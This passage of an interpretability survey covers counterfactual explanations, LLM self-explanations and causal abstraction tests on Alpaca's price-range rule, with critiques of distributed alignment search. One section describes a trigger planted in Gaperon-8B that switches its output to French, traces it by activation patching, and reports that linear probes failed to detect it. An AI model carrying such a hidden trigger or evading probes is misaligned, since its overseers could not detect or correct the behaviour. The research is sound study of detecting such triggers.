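Their repair, RobX, draws random points around a proposed counterfactual and computes a stability score, the average of the model's outputs minus their standard deviation. If the score is too low, RobX moves the counterfactual toward a real example that passes the test. If the debt ratio is safely low, an income of exactly 40 has a score of 0, because half of the random points fall on each side of the border, so the average and the standard deviation are both one half. The score rises to 0.48 at one noise width above 40 and to 0.83 at two.

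RobX's counterfactuals remained valid in nearly 100 percent of cases, but they require more of the applicant and depend on a noise width, which the analyst must again choose. Dutta and colleagues aim only for robustness to small changes in the model. They argue that after a major change, such as an economic shift that alters lending, the advice should change as well. They also consider having the bank honor its earlier advice, but object that the bank would then have to store every recommendation and might accept one applicant while refusing another with almost identical data.

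### Minimal edits to a text

Text has no thresholds that divide its possible versions into a few regions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about 2.6 million versions that differ in one token and about 3 trillion that differ in two. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes two common ways to generate counterfactuals for text: changing keywords, or having a separate language model write candidates. One can then run the classifier on each candidate and keep the smallest edit that changes the output, which might be adding "not" to "the food was good".

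A single run of the classifier can confirm that an edit works, without needing gradients at points between tokens. According to the same paper, proving that no smaller edit works is computationally challenging because the space of possible texts is unconstrained. A weaker check is to test only smaller versions of the same edit. If an edit replaces four words, there are 14 ways to undo some but not all of the replacements, and running the classifier on the 14 resulting texts shows whether any replacements were unnecessary.

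Language models can also write counterfactuals for their own answers, without a search. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested models of several families and sizes and found that they sometimes struggle to produce them. Even when a model produces one, its prediction for the edited input is often inconsistent with its counterfactual reasoning.

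*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* also judges these explanations unreliable. It includes a task about house prices, where distance is easier to measure than in free text. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 70B for a minimal change. In its written reasoning, the model worked out how far apart the options were but never tried to predict its own answer for the changed house. In terms of the search at the start of this section, it minimized d without checking that f(x) = y. A model can produce a sensible edit this way from general knowledge about houses, but the edit would reveal little about the model's own decision.

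*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests ten Llama and Qwen models on judging sentiment and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It checks whether the edits change the prediction, whether they are minimal, and whether they alter the evidence relevant to the decision. The last check is useful because an edit can change an answer by accident, for example by making the sentence ungrammatical.

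### A border without a mechanism

All these explanations depend only on a model's outputs, which is sometimes an advantage. For example, the two trees from Filom and colleagues compute the same function, so they must have the same counterfactual, abductive and contrastive explanations, even though their path-dependent SHAP scores differ.

For the same reason, a counterfactual shows that a border exists but not how the model computes it. Suppose one program compares income with 40 and the debt ratio with 0.3, while another looks up the applicant in a stored table of every approved combination. Their outputs are identical, so every search described here returns the same answers for both. Telling them apart requires looking inside, for example by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as it would under the proposed mechanism.

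## Causal abstraction of a price-range rule in the Alpaca model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for a rule much like the bank's inside Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two amounts, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and no otherwise. It then gave a price below ten dollars. The two amounts were always 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower or wider ranges. With these ranges, it answered about 85 percent of prompts correctly.

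A program could apply this rule in several ways, and Wu and colleagues wrote down four.

| Candidate | Inner variable | How it reaches the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Is the price above the lower bound? (true or false) | Yes if this is true and the price is below the upper bound |
| Both bounds | Is the price above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | Yes if both are true |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | Yes if the price is within half the range's width of the middle |
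| Whole range | The pair of bounds | Yes if the price lies inside |

All four always give the correct answer and differ only in the value they compute along the way.

### Swapping one value between two runs

Each candidate is a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, so it also predicts what happens if someone sets a variable directly. A causal abstraction is a tested claim that such a model describes what a network computes. The claim includes an alignment, which assigns each inner variable to a part of the network's internal state. The claim is true if changing a variable in the causal model always has the same effect on the answer as changing the aligned part of the network.

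The test is called an interchange intervention, and in a network it is a form of activation patching. It takes two inputs, a base and a source. The analyst runs the causal model on the base but sets one variable to the value it has on the source. The analyst then runs the network on the base, replaces the aligned part of its state with the values from the source, and checks whether the network and the causal model give the same answer.

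In an example from Wu and colleagues, the base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer is no for both, since the first price is below its range and the second is above its range. The candidates predict different results for a swap.

| Swapped variable | Value in the base | Value from the source | Predicted answer |
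|---|---|---|---|
| Price above lower bound | False | True | Yes |
| Price below upper bound | True | False | No |
| Midpoint | 5.00 | 6.00 | No, since 1.50 is 4.50 away |
| Whole range | 2.50 to 7.50 | 3.50 to 8.50 | No |

The first row is the most informative because a network can't pass this test by copying the source's answer. After the swap, the causal model combines "above the lower bound" from the source with "below the upper bound" from the base and outputs yes, which neither run does by itself.

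The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network N and the causal model A agree:

$$\text{IIA}=\Pr_{b,s}\big[\,N_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here b is the base, s is the source, and $Z\leftarrow s$ means that variable Z, or the part of the network aligned with it, takes its value from the source.

### Learning where the network stores a variable

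The test requires knowing which part of the state to swap. A variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons hold v + u and v − u, where v is the variable of interest. In the base run, v = −1 and u = 2, so the neurons are 1 and −3. In the source run, v = 1 and u = −2, so they are −1 and 3. Copying only the first neuron from the source into the base gives −1 and −3, which corresponds to v = −2 and u = 1, values that occur in neither run. The correct swap takes v from the source and keeps u from the base, which gives 3 and −1.

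Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns a rotation of the state that separates such variables. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the internal states on the base and the source, the swapped state is

$$h'=R^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot Rh_b+m\odot Rh_s\big)$$

where R is the rotation and m is a mask, with a 1 for each rotated coordinate to copy from the source and a 0 for each one to keep. Training adjusts R by gradient descent so that the network's answers after a swap match the causal model's, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

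In the original method, the analyst had to choose how many coordinates to swap. Wu and colleagues made this number learnable by replacing the hard edge of the mask with a logistic curve. If the edge is at coordinate 300, then coordinate k gets a weight of roughly $1/(1+e^{-(300-k)/\beta})$. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, which raises the weight of coordinate 290 from 0.55 to 1 and lowers that of coordinate 310 from 0.45 to 0. For the final test, they round every weight to 0 or 1.

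Alpaca's state at each token has 4,096 coordinates, so each rotation has 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues trained each rotation on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They repeated this at seven layers and at each token from the first digit of the price onward.

### Which candidates fitted

The table gives each candidate's highest score over all layers and tokens, and the approximate score of a random rotation.

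| Candidate | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two models with true-or-false variables beat a random rotation by 36 to 40 points, while the other two beat it by only 10 to 12. Picking the best of many locations and of three training runs raises every score a little. But with 1,000 test examples, the standard error of a single score is 1 to 1.5 points, so this selection can't plausibly explain a gap this wide.

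The first two candidate models are compatible, because a network that checks both price bounds also satisfies the lower-bound model. Wu and colleagues attribute the two-variable model's slightly lower score to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

Wu and colleagues also use the scores to infer where the computation happens. For the causal model with both bounds, the score reaches 0.83 at layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, where a random rotation scores 0.53. It drops at the next few tokens and is high again at the last token. They conclude that Alpaca finishes the checks at the earlier token and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

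Each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the state, or about 200 to 400 coordinates. A true-or-false value needs only one, so these parts of the state probably carry other information. In the original paper on distributed alignment search, one network had a perfectly aligned variable for whether one word entails another, yet that part of its state could be broken down further into the identities of the words.

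### A discrete variable in a continuous network

This method suits threshold behavior for two reasons. First, it measures the effect of finite swaps, so the answer doesn't need to respond to a tiny change in price. Second, the explanation can itself contain a threshold. The causal model with both bounds represents the rule's "and" directly, which the attribution scores for the loan rule couldn't do, and each swap tests part of that model.

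However, a true-or-false variable in the explanation doesn't imply a true-or-false value in the network. Alpaca could instead store the margin by which the price exceeds the lower bound, which is −1.00 in the base above and 6.00 in the source, and check only later whether it is positive. Swapping the margins would then change the answer exactly as swapping the true-or-false values does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a part of the state behaviorally binary if it affects later processing only through its sign. The gradient with respect to such a part is zero except where the sign changes, but a swap that changes the sign can change the output however far apart the two values are.

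The search for a rotation still depends on smoothness. Gradient descent needs useful slopes through the mask and all the layers after the swap, and it can settle on a poor rotation, so Wu and colleagues caution that a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is absent. As in FOCUS, which smoothed decision trees to look for counterfactuals, the gradient only guides the search. The final score here comes from real swaps in the unsmoothed model. But a successful swap is supposed to show how the network normally works, which is a stronger claim than FOCUS's, that a change to the input reverses the decision.

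One threat to that claim is that a swapped state may be out of distribution. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centered at the origin, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the disc. Rotating the axes doesn't avoid the problem, because a disc looks the same from every angle. When Grant and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment, the swapped states differed measurably from natural ones.

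The difference between swapped and natural states is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is what they call pernicious if it activates a pathway the network never uses on real text, because the swap can then produce the predicted answer by the wrong mechanism. As a partial remedy, they added a training term that keeps swapped states closer to natural ones. In the Alpaca setting, this reduced the difference without lowering swap accuracy. The term reduces harmless and pernicious differences alike, so the reduction doesn't show which kind was present.

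In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily the search finds swaps that work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. They planted extra pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when a swap pushed later layers outside their normal range. Liu and Chen then turned pathways off to see whether successful swaps had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful swaps found by distributed alignment search got most of their effect from a planted pathway.

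Distrusting swapped states that lie far from natural ones did worse than guessing on the pronoun task, because the swaps that worked by the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen had more success by holding each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the swap's effect disappeared. This test separated right from wrong mechanisms well when individual neurons left their range, but often failed when only the combination of their values was unusual.

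Planted pathways show that a successful swap can rely on neurons outside their normal range, but not how often this happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, it happened in at most 0.8 percent of successful swaps. In Qwen2.5-7B, it happened in about 30 percent of successful swaps on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the model appears to use.

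### A trigger that switches the language

Patching can also locate a switch without a full causal model. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a French and English model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during training. When three particular Latin words, nine tokens in all, follow an English text, the model continues in French. The model favored French on 98 percent of prompts with the trigger and on 12 percent with the same nine tokens in random order.

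The order of whole words matters much less. When each word's tokens stayed in order, five of the six word orders worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70 percent of the time.

To find the mechanism, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, which turns the output back toward English. They then restored one internal state at a time from the intact run and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

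$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{intact}}-D_{\text{noise}}}$$

D is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. It was typically about 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 with noise, so a restored value of 2.3 would be a 50 percent recovery.

Restoring the state at the last token had little effect in the first layers and nearly its full effect from about layer 7 onward. Between those points, attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens, and no single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal mostly just persists at the last token. The MLP block in the final layer, layer 31, then turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62 percent of the effect.

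In the reverse experiment, Kulumba and colleagues took an intact run and replaced the state at the last token with its noisy version. This removed the preference for French at every layer they tried, and they conclude that the whole signal passes through this position. Part of this result was guaranteed, however. The last token of the prompt is also the last token of the trigger, so replacing its state in an early layer damages the trigger itself. The model's output is computed from the same position at the end of the network, so replacing the state there must remove the effect. The evidence for their conclusion therefore comes from the middle layers, where information from the other trigger tokens could still have reached the output.

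Noise was a crude way to remove the trigger. In 6 of 10 inspected cases, it made the model write repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with the embeddings of common English words instead of noise. The results agreed within about 3 points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 recovery was 47 percent instead of 1 percent. The late-layer findings therefore seem solid, but the exact point where the signal forms depends on how one removes the trigger.

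A standard check also failed to detect the signal. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell French from English using the model's internal states. In many middle and late layers, the classifiers labeled triggered prompts as English, even though replacing the state in those layers still removed the switch to French. They suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's normal direction for French, but this is less certain because they found no stable direction for French in most of those layers.

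The trigger resembles a discrete switch because it depends on a whole sequence of tokens and changes the model's output from one language to another. When the tokens were scrambled, typical values of D were far from the triggered values. A local explanation of an ordinary English prompt cannot reveal such a switch, because neither deleting words nor slightly changing their embeddings adds the trigger.

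The gradual rise in recovery from layer to layer doesn't contradict this, because it describes how the signal builds up through the network rather than how the output responds to a partial trigger. The results for reversed words and scrambled tokens also show that the switch isn't perfectly sharp.

In the price study's terms, the simplest causal model has one true-or-false variable, "the trigger is present", which selects the language. Restoring the state at the last token is a rough interchange test of this causal model. It also copies everything else in that state, so it can't show that the language model stores this variable separately.

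### Unrestricted maps fit almost anything

The most general objection to causal abstraction concerns the alignment, which maps network states to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The proof's main technical assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states, and that at every layer some state produces each possible answer.

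The map can act roughly as a lookup table. If every input produces a distinct state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its state, work out the value the algorithm would compute, and choose a state that makes the network give the required answer. In that case the map runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result. The assumption of distinct states is realistic for transformers, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different states.

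This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a model completes a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the other name mentioned earlier. Their algorithm for the task had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With neural networks as maps, the algorithm fitted Pythia language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

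One answer is to restrict the map. Wu and colleagues allow only rotations, which can't act as a general lookup table. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's ability during training. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network uses a variable but stores it nonlinearly, the search can miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

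A second answer is to test the alignment on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it scored low. Wu and colleagues ran several tests of this kind.

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Swap score |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Same rotation, range 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated sentence placed before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
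| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The second row is especially convincing. A rotation that only encoded which prices go with which answers should fail on the new range, because a price of 4.00 is below the first range but inside the second.

They also searched a LLaMA model with random weights. Even when the search could only learn rotations, some swaps scored up to 69 percent, about as well as always giving the most common answer. The search could also find parts of the state that made this random model answer "dog" or "give". But the scores fell to zero on all the transfer tests and on a second random model. A high swap score on the training task is therefore weak evidence by itself, and most of the evidence for the price rule comes from these controls.

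### When a part does more than the whole

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't solve everything. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from the puzzling published finding that swapping a learned part of a state often changes the output more than swapping the entire state.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output score. To first order, swapping only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes the score by

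$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

In an example with two coordinates, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state or only its component along Δ changes the score by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the score by 1.207, because it also moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the real inputs never change. Swapping along the perpendicular direction changes the score by −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1.

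If w is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the coordinate that changes, so a full swap has no effect. The halfway direction still gives 0.5. A search trained to maximize the effect will find such directions, whether or not the network uses them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared distributed alignment search with full swaps at 18,221 locations in six language models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the full swap at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had an effect where a full swap had no significant one, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. When they changed only the training objective, from producing the correct answer to matching the effect of a full swap, most of the excess effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the excess comes largely from the objective.

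They recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of a full swap at the same location, and treating any excess as a product of the training. They also suggest repeating the swap with attention patterns held fixed, since much of the excess inside a network comes from increased attention to the swapped state.

The best swap score in the price study, 0.90, is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state, but a direction trained to produce correct answers could also raise the score. The same doubt applies to their test using only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. The swap score was still 0.71, and they concluded that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. A learned direction that has a stronger effect than the model's own state could also turn a near miss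 into a correct answer.

On the price task, a full swap is a fair control only when the base and source differ in the variable being tested and agree on the other. In the worked example, copying the entire final state from the source would give the source's answer, no, while the causal model predicts yes. A fair pair could share the range 2.50 to 7.50, with a base price of 1.50 and a source price of 5.00. Both prices are below the upper bound, so only the first check changes, and a full swap should turn no into yes wherever the network has stored the result. If the learned part succeeds at a location where the full swap doesn't, that is poor evidence that Alpaca stores the variable there.

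Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test Alpaca or any other instruction-tuned model, and they swapped only one direction at a time inside networks, not hundreds. Their results are a reason to rerun the price study with this control, but they don't refute the study.

### Someone has to supply the hypothesis

Distributed alignment search finds where a variable is, but an analyst must first say which variable to look for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". Gradients and LIME don't require the analyst to guess a variable first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can test only the causal models they think of, and their four candidates are a small sample of the ways to check a price.

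In return, the method can produce evidence against a hypothesis. The midpoint and whole-range models are sensible programs that always give the right answer, but the swaps still suggested that Alpaca doesn't work that way. Attribution scores provide no comparable prediction about what happens inside the network.

A hypothesis can score well without being the only correct one. The lower-bound model and the two-bound model both fit Alpaca, and Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for the finding that many algorithms can align with the same network. Comparing candidates helps most when they predict different answers to the same kinds of swap, as the midpoint and the lower-bound check do in the worked example.

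All four candidates also describe the task as a person would solve it, so none of them predicts Alpaca's errors, which occur on 15 percent of prompts. A better causal model would reproduce those errors. If Alpaca misjudged prices close to a bound, for example, one could shift that bound slightly in the causal model and test whether its swap score rises. Wu and colleagues leave modeling the errors to future work.
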